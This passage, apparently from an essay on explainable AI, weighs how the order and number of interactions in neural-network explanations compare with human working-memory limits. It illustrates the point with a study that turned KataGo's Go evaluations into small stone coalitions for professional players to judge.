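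A fairer comparison would measure people and networks in the same way. Researchers could mask words in a film review, ask people how positive each version sounds, and compute the interactions from their ratings. The ratings would probably contain some interactions above order four, because people also group words and combine the results in steps. Alternatively, researchers could measure how many signals a network combines in one internal step, though fan-in gives only an upper limit on that number.

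The number of interactions matters as well as their order. Ten words form 45 pairs. To predict the effect of masking one word in a model that uses every pair, a reader has to add the word's own effect to nine pair interactions. Each addition is simple, but the reader may get the right number and still have little idea how the model works. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* points out that keeping separate pieces of information in mind for later also adds to mental load. Fifty second-order terms could therefore be as unmanageable for a reader as one sixth-order term, even though each is well within the limit of four.

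*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) argues that the capacity limits found in psychology are a reason to keep explanations short, but that only experiments with explanations of machine learning models can determine how short. We therefore can't use those limits to determine how long a list of interactions can be before readers stop understanding it.

### What Go players made of a network's interactions

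Zhou and colleagues ran into both problems when they tried to use KataGo to teach people about Go. KataGo has beaten top human players, so its evaluations of a position might reflect patterns that people don't know. High-order interactions dominated the first results, but the researchers regarded them as special shapes from a single game, of little use to a learner. In one example, three third-order interactions from one position also appeared in another, but an eighth-order one did not.

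Even after the corrections that weakened the high orders, explaining the score of one position took about 100 to 250 interactions, which Zhou and colleagues considered too many to teach. They turned instead to coalitions, small groups of stones that recur in many interactions. A coalition T receives a share of every interaction S that contains it:

φ(T) = Σ (|T|/|S|) × effect of S, summed over all sets S that contain T

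The effect of S includes its AND and OR effects. A coalition of three stones receives the whole effect of an interaction among just those stones, three-quarters of the effect if the interaction includes one more stone, and three-fifths if it includes two more. Positive values favor white and negative values favor black.

The researchers marked 50 coalitions with guidance from professional players who co-wrote the paper. The paper shows 16 of them, from four games, and most have three or four stones. Some of the values made sense to the players. In one game, adding a white stone to a group lowered the group's value for white, and the players agreed that the stone contributed little. In another, they said a similar drop occurred because the shape already on the board made the extra stone a wasted move.

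Other values confused them. In one position, stones 6, 7 and 8 together favored white by 1.00, while stones 3, 6 and 7 favored black by 1.15. In another, stones 1, 2, 3 and 4 favored white by 1.34, but replacing stone 4 with stone 9 changed this to 1.71 in favor of black. Zhou and colleagues present such cases as shapes beyond current human understanding of Go. They may be, but a coalition's value also combines interactions with different sets of other stones, and it doesn't show which of those stones are responsible, which a player would need to know. A value near zero may come from large effects that cancel.

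Zhou and colleagues made the coalitions small enough for a person to consider by using the kind of grouping that Halford and colleagues describe, with the same loss of detail. The number of stones may also overstate the difficulty for professionals, who can recognize a familiar shape as one thing. They might find a familiar eight-stone pattern easier than a three-stone pattern whose value depends on stones they haven't been shown.

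The study reports what the players said but does not test whether they learned anything from the coalitions. Researchers could test this by showing players the coalitions from one set of games and asking them to predict KataGo's scores in another. They could also vary the number of coalitions separately from their size to see which overwhelms players first.
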